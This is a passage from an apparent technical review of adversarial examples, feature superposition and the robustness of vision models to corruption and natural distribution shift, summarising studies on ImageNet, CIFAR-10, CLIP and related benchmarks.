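*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) offers a geometric account of how such sensitivities develop. Natural images lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. In this model, the decision boundary moves very close to this surface early in training. Training then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that each example is on the correct side.

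In this account, a steep gradient perpendicular to the surface helps the network fit the data, because a shallow dimple is then enough to change the label. It also lets a tiny perpendicular shift cross the boundary. Such a shift looks like noise because it doesn't move the image towards real examples of the other class.

The dimpled account overlaps with the subspace theorem but differs on where the steep gradient comes from. In the theorem, the steep gradient is left over from the starting weights and training cannot change it, whereas in the dimpled account training can build it up, but only if the data give some gradient in the perpendicular direction. A curved surface would do this, and so would the flat surface in one of Shamir and colleagues' demonstrations, which sits at a constant height of 0.5 instead of zero. Weight decay should therefore remove leftover sensitivity more easily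 than the sensitivity that dimples need.

Recent measurements in larger networks fit the general picture. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they found the shortest shift that changed the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and it was usually short in the directions between these as well, so the boundary is close to an image throughout a large subspace. The training method affected these distances much more than the architecture or test accuracy did. Paiton and colleagues did not test whether the directions were off-data or left over from the starting weights, so the results don't distinguish between the explanations.

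### Larger networks

The theorems about leftover weights and large margins concern two-layer networks, and their assumptions limit how far they apply to other networks. In a convolutional network, every position in the image shares the same small filters, so no weight applies only to a single unused pixel. Leftover sensitivity could only be to patterns that appear in no patch of any training image. Weight decay also shrinks leftover weights in networks that train for long enough. If each step shrinks them by 0.003%, about 5% of their starting value remains after 100,000 steps.

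In a language model, the closest equivalent to an unused pixel is a token that never appears in the training text. Its embedding gets no gradient through the input layer. But a new layout for a multiple-choice question usually consists of common tokens, so unused input weights are unlikely to explain why a model's answer changes with the layout. The same argument could apply to deeper layers, which take activations as inputs, if an unfamiliar layout produces combinations of activations that never occurred in training, but none of these theorems covers that case.

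Underspecification has the most direct support in large networks, since D'Amour and colleagues observed it in BiT and BERT. Vanishing gradients and the small weight of rare inputs follow from the form of the loss, so they apply to networks of any size. How much they matter for a language model depends on how it is trained. A model that sees most of its text only once never fits all its examples confidently, so its gradients don't vanish in the same way, but a rare layout still contributes little to its average loss.

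## What adversarial examples show about learned representations

An attacker can change a photograph of a mug by a few brightness levels per pixel so that a classifier labels it a bowl, while people still see the same mug. A strictly invariant representation would be identical for both versions of the photograph. Adversarial examples in images are therefore the worst-case test of the claim that trained networks are unaffected by nuisance variation.

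### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the simplest case, a linear score w·x with one weight per input. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The best attack raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, which moves the score by

ε · Σ|wᵢ|.

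The attack changes each input by at most ε, but the effects on the score add up, so the total effect grows with the number of inputs d. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size m, the attack moves the score by εmd, while random changes typically move it by εm√d.

A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels has d = 150,528 inputs. Suppose each weight is +1/√d or −1/√d, a common size at the start of training, and ε is 1/255, or one brightness level. The attack moves the score by 1.52, while random noise moves it by about 0.004. For a 32×32 colour image with weights chosen by the same rule, the attack moves the score by 0.22.

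Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extended this to deep networks. For a small ε, the best attack raises the loss L by about

ε · Σ|∂L/∂xᵢ|.

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the damage grows in proportion to d, but they did not account for starting weights being smaller in networks with more inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, at the start of training, the sum grows as √d for a wide class of common architectures. In their experiments, this growth persisted after both ordinary training and adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed at each step to raise the loss. Stronger penalties on the gradient reduced the growth and eventually removed it.

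They also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and suggest that networks may return to something like their untrained behaviour away from the training data. Chen and colleagues measured a similar gap in VGG-11. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues continued training after the loss had reached its minimum, test accuracy could still improve, but the networks became much more vulnerable. Haldar and colleagues reported that very long training made networks more robust, and this conflict is another reason to treat their gains with caution.

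Sensitivity to adversarial perturbations is present before training begins. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that random networks of fixed depth have adversarial examples when the input has many dimensions, because the networks behave almost linearly. Training would therefore have to remove this sensitivity to make such networks robust.

Simple attacks based on this calculation work well. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by ε in whichever direction raised the loss, according to the gradient. With ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read digits after changes of this size.

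*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that networks are not linear over the distance an attack covers. A ReLU network is linear within each of many input regions, and the path to an adversarial image crosses more of these regions than a path in a random direction. This refutes the literal version of the linear explanation. The first-order estimate can still be accurate if the slope changes little between regions, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it closely matched their measurements.

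### How the change grows through the layers

Measurements inside networks show that adversarial attacks change the representation substantially. In principle, an attack could flip the output while barely changing the representation, if the mug's activations already lay close to the decision boundary.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that in one CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack that changed an average of 0.21% of the input values altered 19.45% of the values in the last hidden layer. The changes grew with depth. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) finds that adversarial changes grow faster than random ones of the same size. In the network's third stage, the random changes shrank, while the adversarial ones rose sharply towards the end. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) similarly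 reports that sensitivity to an attack increased layer by layer, while sensitivity to random noise peaked at the third layer.

If each of ten layers enlarges a change by a factor of 1.5 relative to the ordinary activations, the growth compounds to a factor of about 58. However, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) finds that most of the growth occurs at a small number of transitions between layers.

A layer can amplify a tiny difference in its input without adding information, and the amplified difference then has more influence on later layers. This is consistent with Achille and Soatto's corollary that information about a nuisance cannot increase with depth. The corollary therefore doesn't limit how much an attack can change the last layer's activations.

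*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured distances between images' representations in the last convolutional layer. Many adversarial images were unusually far from real images of their true class, and most were close to images of the class the attacker had chosen.

Some attacks target the representation itself. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a method by Sabour and colleagues that makes small changes to one image until its hidden activations resemble those of another. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) used a related procedure on the layer just before the output, adjusting a photograph until its activations were close to those of a target photograph from a different class. The adjusted photograph looked almost the same as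 the original with ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but with adversarially trained classifiers it showed recognisable parts of the target, such as a fish's fins.

This is strong evidence that the fault lies at least partly in the layers before the output layer. If pictures of a mug and a bowl produce nearly the same activations, replacing the output layer will not help, because the new one would still have to tell those activations apart.

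### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Why do networks have these sensitive directions? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them correspond to real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

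so that it predicts the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails this second test is a non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards both kinds, so a network will learn non-robust features that an attacker can reverse.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. They took each training image, chose a target class, and altered the image slightly until an existing network assigned it to that class. They relabelled the image with the target class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pairs and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

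In one version of the experiment, they chose a random target class for each image, and in the other they gave all images of a class the same wrong label. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
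| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is more surprising because the visible patterns would lead a network to the wrong answer. If every dog in training has the label "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like would label the dogs in the test set as cats and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned must also apply to ordinary photographs.

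In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a considerably more robust network than ordinary training on the original images.

### Replies to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that altering an image towards "cat" might also add faint traces of patterns that people do use. A linear classifier he trained on robust features alone reached 23.5% accuracy with the random-target data, so such traces explain part of that result. With the fixed-target data it reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing, so the traces do not explain that more surprising result.

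*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran searched for input changes that fooled one network but did not affect an ensemble of ten others. These attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on the original network but only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained one. Standard attacks succeeded on the new network 52.1% of the time.

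He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of attack. After training on standard adversarial examples, a new network classified 23.7% of test images correctly and gave 40.4% the wrong label used in training. With the attacks that did not transfer, these figures were 2.5% and 75.9%. The network in the second case had learned the visible patterns under the wrong labels, because the alterations contained nothing that helped it classify new images.

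Nakkiran also built a dataset in which no fragile pattern predicts the label. Every image was all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained to 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 of these images gave different predictions for almost all test images after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

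This example fits the theory of low-information weights rather well, because memorising wrong labels requires storing information in the weights, and here sensitivity appeared along with the memorisation. But Nakkiran did not measure that information, and large networks are also vulnerable on datasets with few wrong labels.

In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that such "bugs" exist but argued that fixing them would not be enough while useful non-robust features remained. They said they had not meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the data alone are responsible.

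Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. They built datasets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways, three of which used no labels. One of the label-free methods, contrastive learning, teaches a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10, it kept 79% of its usual accuracy when trained on robust features and 43% when trained on non-robust ones. The worst of the four methods kept 31% on non-robust features.

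Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. However, they extracted these features from a supervised classifier, so other learning methods may rely on different fragile patterns. They also found that ordinary training on the "robust" dataset gave only limited robustness under AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks. This challenges Ilyas and colleagues more directly, because it shows that cleaning the data in this way is not a reliable defence.

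Under the theory of minimal representations, useful non-robust features are not nuisances, because they predict the label, just as the light does in the collection where the photographer shot every mug at noon. A minimal representation can therefore retain them.

### Features packed into too few dimensions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores features rather than which features it learns. Many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of activations. A layer with 100 units has room for only 100 directions at right angles, but it can store more features if their directions overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, works because few features are active at once. But the overlap causes interference, where activating one feature slightly activates others. Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that attackers might exploit this interference.

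Suppose a "bowl" feature overlaps with 100 other features by 0.1 each. On an ordinary photograph of a mug, one of those 100 might be active at strength 1, which adds 0.1 to the "bowl" reading. The network can learn to ignore readings below 0.2. But an attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, well above that threshold.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and reconstructs them. The network packs in more features when each is active less often. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 versions, varying how often features were active, and found that versions with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, so it also depends on how the features are arranged.

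They then applied adversarial training to the toy networks, which reduced the number of features per dimension. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in ordinary networks as in robust ones. This result is only about toy networks, where the features are known and the overlap can be calculated exactly.

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real classifier, ResNet-18 on ImageNet, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features. The activations of more robust versions were easier to rebuild, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Because they varied adversarial training deliberately, the comparison supports a causal effect of that training on how easily the activations can be rebuilt. The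 reduction in superposition is only an inference, because activations that vary along fewer directions might also be easier to rebuild.

In ResNet-18, a strong attack that takes many steps raised the average number of active features from 36 to 40 in the first layer and from 126 to 351 in the last stage. Interference would produce such an increase, but the increase alone doesn't show that interference caused the errors.

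Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which the correct answer can be recalculated after any attack. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the label is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers and then scores k classes. If Wₑ is the compression matrix and w_j is the direction that the network reads for class j, the best attack from class j to class k is proportional to

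Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The attack therefore changes evidence for unrelated classes whenever their directions overlap with this difference. Attacks found by ordinary search closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When m equalled the number of classes, the network kept the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. With m fixed, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes rose. These results are good causal evidence that superposition alone can make a network vulnerable, at least in a simple linear task.

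The theory also explains why an attack on one network often fools another. When correlations in the data led separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks transferred. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements differed and only 5% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. For the classes not involved in the attack, they measured the correlation between how much each class direction overlapped with the attack direction and how much the attack changed that class's score. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten. Ten dimensions are enough to keep ten class directions from overlapping, so overlap explains little about the attacks in that case. These correlations describe the form of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed.

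Superposition may complicate the theory of minimal representations, because restricting activations to fewer dimensions might remove nuisance information but increase interference between the remaining features. A wide layer that carries few bits could in principle limit both nuisance information and interference. Weight decay might involve a similar tradeoff. It shrinks leftover weights, but in the vision transformers without a narrow layer, increasing it from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

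### Which explanations are compatible

The first-order calculation explains how small changes can add up to a large one. It does little to explain why a trained network is sensitive in one direction rather than another, so it is compatible with all the other explanations.

Non-robust features and off-data directions are rival explanations of any particular attack. If an alteration works only because of leftover weights in off-data directions, training a new network on such alterations should not help it classify ordinary photographs. The fixed-target experiment shows that standard attacks contain something useful for that task. Nakkiran's attacks work without containing anything useful, so one network can have both weaknesses. How much each contributes probably depends on the search method, and a defence against one may not stop the other.

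Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility mainly as a property of patterns in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that, under superposition, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what its direction overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelled images work as training data because the alterations activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. If so, the alterations need not correspond to fragile patterns in natural photographs.

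Reducing superposition in a large network, while keeping its data and accuracy the same, could help decide between these accounts. If robustness rose substantially, fragile patterns in the data could not be the whole explanation. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this in real networks, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

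RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack and lowers a classifier's score if a stronger attack is known. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its full range.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with extra images, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
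| Best entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best classifier still fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack. Measured accuracy may be too high, since a better attack can only lower it. For example, one 2024 classifier had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to its defence.

Accuracy under attack is lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best entry on RobustBench has 75.22% accuracy on ordinary images and 42.66% under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated an average of 46.69% under attack across 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models, even though the permitted change there is only 4/255.

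Larger networks and more data help when combined with adversarial training. One method, using 100 million generated images, reached 58.50% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images with a small network, 63.38% with a larger one and 66.10% with the largest. Another method, with a single architecture, went from 57.14% to 65.87% when its developers trained on extra images. The method with the best result used 300 million generated images.

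There is much less evidence that size and data help on their own. The leaderboard's only ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network scores zero, but it is mid-sized, so it doesn't show what happens at larger scales. Progress on the leaderboard has also slowed. When Bunzel audited it in July 2026, the newest CIFAR-10 entries dated from 2024. Researchers may have moved on to other problems rather than reached a limit.

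RobustBench covers classifiers, so these figures don't carry over to large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The first-order argument still applies to the image-processing part of these models, because its activations vary smoothly with the pixels, but it gives no estimate of how often an attack would change a model's answer.

### From the worst case to the average case

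An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 0.0% accuracy under attack is not strictly invariant near any image it classifies correctly. This is worse than the earlier example of twenty lamps, where a single pattern caused every failure, because here almost every image has its own change that causes an error, and a search finds it quickly.

Yet the same classifier's score could carry almost no information about pixel noise. In the linear example with 150,528 inputs, random changes of one brightness level moved the score by about 0.004. If scores on ordinary photographs are roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the score carries about 0.00001 bits of information about the noise. An attack within the same limits moves the score by 1.52, which is about 388 standard deviations of the noise's effect. So the classifier could be almost perfectly invariant in the statistical sense and still fail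 under attack on every image.

Adversarial examples show that ordinary training does not produce strict invariance, but it may still make representations nearly independent of nuisances on average. They are also weak evidence about everyday robustness. A network that is robust to every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail when someone switches on a lamp, because new lighting can change many pixels by much more.

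## How vision models respond to corruption and natural distribution shift

Fog, blur or a new camera angle can change a photograph much more than an adversarial attack does, but nobody chooses them to make a particular network fail. They therefore test average-case robustness, which is closer to what the theory of minimal representations covers. A classifier using a representation that contains little information about fog should be almost as accurate on foggy photographs as on clear ones, at least if the training data included fog.

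### Corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the benchmark ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital artefacts such as pixelation. Because each corrupted image comes from an original with a known label, any loss of accuracy is due to the corruption.

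Fog hides objects more than a change in brightness does, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an early deep network, on the same corruption. If E(s,c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) of the network / Σₛ E(s,c) of AlexNet.

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures how much corruption worsens the network's performance.

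A network can have a better corruption error than AlexNet but a worse relative corruption error. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's average error from 43.5% to 80% and a newer network's from 23.9% to 61%. The newer network's corruption error is 61/80, or 76%. Its error rose by 37.1 points and AlexNet's by 36.5, so its relative corruption error is 37.1/36.5, or 102%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, but the relative score hardly changed between AlexNet and the ResNets. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate overall.

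A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests small changes. In one of its sequences, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame, and the score is how often the predicted class changes between frames. Networks of the time were unstable even under such small changes.

### New photographs of the same classes

Other benchmarks use unaltered images from a different source. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) describes ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ObjectNet, which D'Amour and colleagues also used, contains 50,000 photographs with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that 113 of ObjectNet's 313 categories also appear in ImageNet. Researchers compare accuracy on the shared classes with accuracy on the same classes in ImageNet.

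ImageNetV2 was meant to involve almost no distribution shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving paid workers the same labelling instructions. Accuracy on the 10,000 new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test images.

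Chance could explain only about one point of the drop in accuracy on the new images. Each point that models gained on the old test came with about 1.11 points on the new one. This counts against the idea that years of tuning on the old test images had inflated the old scores, because the newest models would then have gained little on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test.

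*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) traced much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to how Recht and colleagues matched the difficulty of the two test sets. They matched images by the share of workers who agreed that an image showed its class, and noise in these estimates biased the comparison. After a correction, only about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained. ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence about robustness to nuisance variation, since a harder photograph may show the object less clearly.

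ObjectNet is a more direct test because its creators deliberately varied things that don't affect the label. They reported that classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. Ali Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that they had tested classifiers on whole cluttered scenes instead of single objects. Cropping the images to the object recovered a good part of the lost accuracy, but a substantial drop remained.

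Computer-generated views can separate the effects of viewpoint from those of clutter. *Objaverse* (2022) tests models on 3D objects, each rendered from 12 random orientations against a plain background. Models were much more likely to recognise an object from at least one of the 12 orientations than from a single random one. Random errors alone would produce some gap, but the size of this one suggests that many models depend on familiar views.

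### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models to see how accuracy before a shift relates to accuracy after it. They rescaled both accuracies so that differences near 0% and 100% counted for more, then plotted one against the other. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variance for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, 99.0% for CIFAR-10 models tested on images with added fog, and 98.4% for models tested on satellite photographs from later years.

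Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as deep networks. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved it only along the line. Some of these settings can change how flat a minimum the model reaches, so flatness may add little robustness to these shifts beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy. However, Miller and colleagues did not measure flatness.

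The pattern has exceptions. In detecting tumours in tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored between about 50% (random guessing) and 95% on images from a new hospital. The relationship was also weak for some artificial corruptions, including Gaussian noise. This agrees with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that copies of ResNet-50 performed very differently on corrupted images.

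Because better models usually do better everywhere, a high score after a shift may reflect general accuracy rather than robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as the distance above the line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f before and after the shift, and β gives the post-shift accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model.

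CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, provides an example. It learned to match 400 million web images with their captions, and it classifies a photograph by choosing the class name that fits best, without training on ImageNet's labels. One version has an accuracy of 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues' line for ordinary models is

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

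For CLIP, this predicts 1.11 × 63.4 − 20.2 = 50.2%, so its effective robustness is 5.8 points. ResNet-152, an ordinary classifier with 78.3% on ImageNet, has a predicted accuracy of 66.7% and an actual one of 67.0%, so its effective robustness is only 0.3 points. It is still the more accurate model on both tests. (Taori and colleagues fit the line to rescaled accuracies, which would change these figures slightly.)

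"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models, many of them designed to be robust. It computed each model's effective robustness, meaning its accuracy on shifted data beyond what its standard test accuracy would predict. Robustness to artificial corruptions was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Only training on more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and among accurate models the gains on newly collected photographs were about two percentage points at most. One network trained on 300 million images still did slightly worse than its standard accuracy predicted.

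A model can also be above the line and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues tested whether classifiers stayed correct across neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to people. On one set of videos, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower on these frames than the same network without adversarial training.

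### How the loss rewards shortcuts

Part of the drop under natural shifts probably comes from shortcuts, such as reliance on the background. Suppose a network is trained to classify photographs of mugs and bowls, with equal numbers of each. The features it can extract from the object's shape indicate the right class in 90% of the training photographs, and those from the background do so in 95%, with independent errors.

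To minimise cross-entropy, the network should add the log odds from the two cues, which are log(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 for shape and log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for the background. It therefore follows the background when the cues disagree. The network is right 95% of the time on data like its training data, but only 50% of the time in kitchens where the background is unrelated to the object. A network that used shape alone would be right 90% of the time in both cases, but its training loss would be higher.

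Limiting the information in the weights would not reliably prevent such a shortcut, and could favour it if the background were simpler to learn than the shape. Common datasets contain such background cues. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), networks can often predict an object's category from images in these datasets after the object has been removed.

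Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. In one experiment, they kept its representation fixed and trained a new output layer on ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2, but it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, and the average over seven natural shifts fell slightly.

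The representation was the same before and after, so the losses came entirely from how the output layer used it. Shortcuts specific to ImageNet would produce this pattern, since ImageNetV2 comes from nearly the same source. Radford and colleagues said they could not tell whether shortcuts were the cause.

Texture is another possible shortcut. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on ImageNet relied more on texture than on shape. Textures such as fur or wood grain are a good guide to an object's class in photographs, but line drawings lack them.

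*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model is trained only on images with natural texture. The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural (fine texture), rendition (flat or simplified texture, as in sketches and paintings) or ambiguous. They used these labels to train classifiers, sorted about 200 million web images with them, and kept only the images classified with confidence. They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million images, varying only the mix of natural images and renditions.

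| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 16 million training images more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by about one point. The architecture and the number of images stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the training data determine how sensitive the network is to style. It is weaker evidence about texture, because sketches also differ from photographs in colour and outline, and the experiment did not measure which cues the networks used.

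### Invariance or exposure

Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. CLIP may have learned representations that ignore style and viewpoint in general, or its training data may have contained so many styles and viewpoints that the test images no longer differed much from it.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested whether captions contribute to CLIP's robustness. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained networks on them. At a given accuracy, these networks were no more robust than networks trained on class labels for the same photographs. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise found that CLIP models trained on these captioned photographs lacked the robustness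 of those trained on web data.

Fang and colleagues then used 15 million captioned photographs from a more varied collection. They pretrained a network on the images alone and used the captions only to find class names for a second stage of training. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% scored by CLIP trained on the same collection. Different prompts and training losses did not explain the robustness either, and earlier work had shown that the number of images alone doesn't. This leaves the kind of images as the main cause, though the experiments don't identify which property matters.

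Near-copies of test images in CLIP's training set explain little of its robustness to distribution shift. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) compared every web image in CLIP's training set with a benchmark of black-and-white sketches. They removed the 8.3 million images that were more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was. A model retrained without those images scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14%.

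This result is compatible with the 2024 experiment, in which training without renditions was so damaging, because the earlier procedure removed only the closest matches. Even after a broader version of that procedure, which covered six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or more than ten million, were renditions. CLIP can therefore recognize a particular sketch without training on a near-copy of it, as long as its training data includes many drawings.

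CLIP probably learned to ignore kinds of variation that its training data contained. This ability extends to new images, so it is more than memorization, but it is not a general ability to ignore irrelevant variation. This fits Braun and colleagues' proof that in linear networks, tolerance of weight noise removes only nuisances that varied during training.

Some transfer between styles does occur. The network trained only on natural images recognised 17.8% of renditions, and networks that had seen more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Training on natural images alone was also enough to match ordinary CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of difficult photographs. The variety of ordinary web photographs may therefore be enough to make a network robust to changes of background and viewpoint.

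CLIP can perform poorly on kinds of images that were rare in its training data. It read digitally rendered text well but classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, worse than a linear classifier on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no images similar to MNIST's in the training data. They wrote that CLIP does little to address brittle generalisation and relies on its training data being varied enough that no input will be unfamiliar.

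### Distortions that the web rarely contains

Blurred and compressed pictures are common online, so ImageNet-C no longer tests how web-trained models handle unfamiliar corruptions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six artificial distortions that should be rare even in web data. It applies each distortion at five intensities to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, for a total of about 131,000 test images.

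On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C was about 70 from a large web dataset, while ImageNet-C was about 40. The study tested 58 vision models, along with the multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% even at high distortion intensities, but on LAION-C it fell much more steeply and varied more between models. Among nine models pretrained on the same two billion web images, accuracy on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks.

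Li and colleagues further trained one large vision transformer on 336,000 images with the same six distortions to check that the distorted images were still recognisable.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
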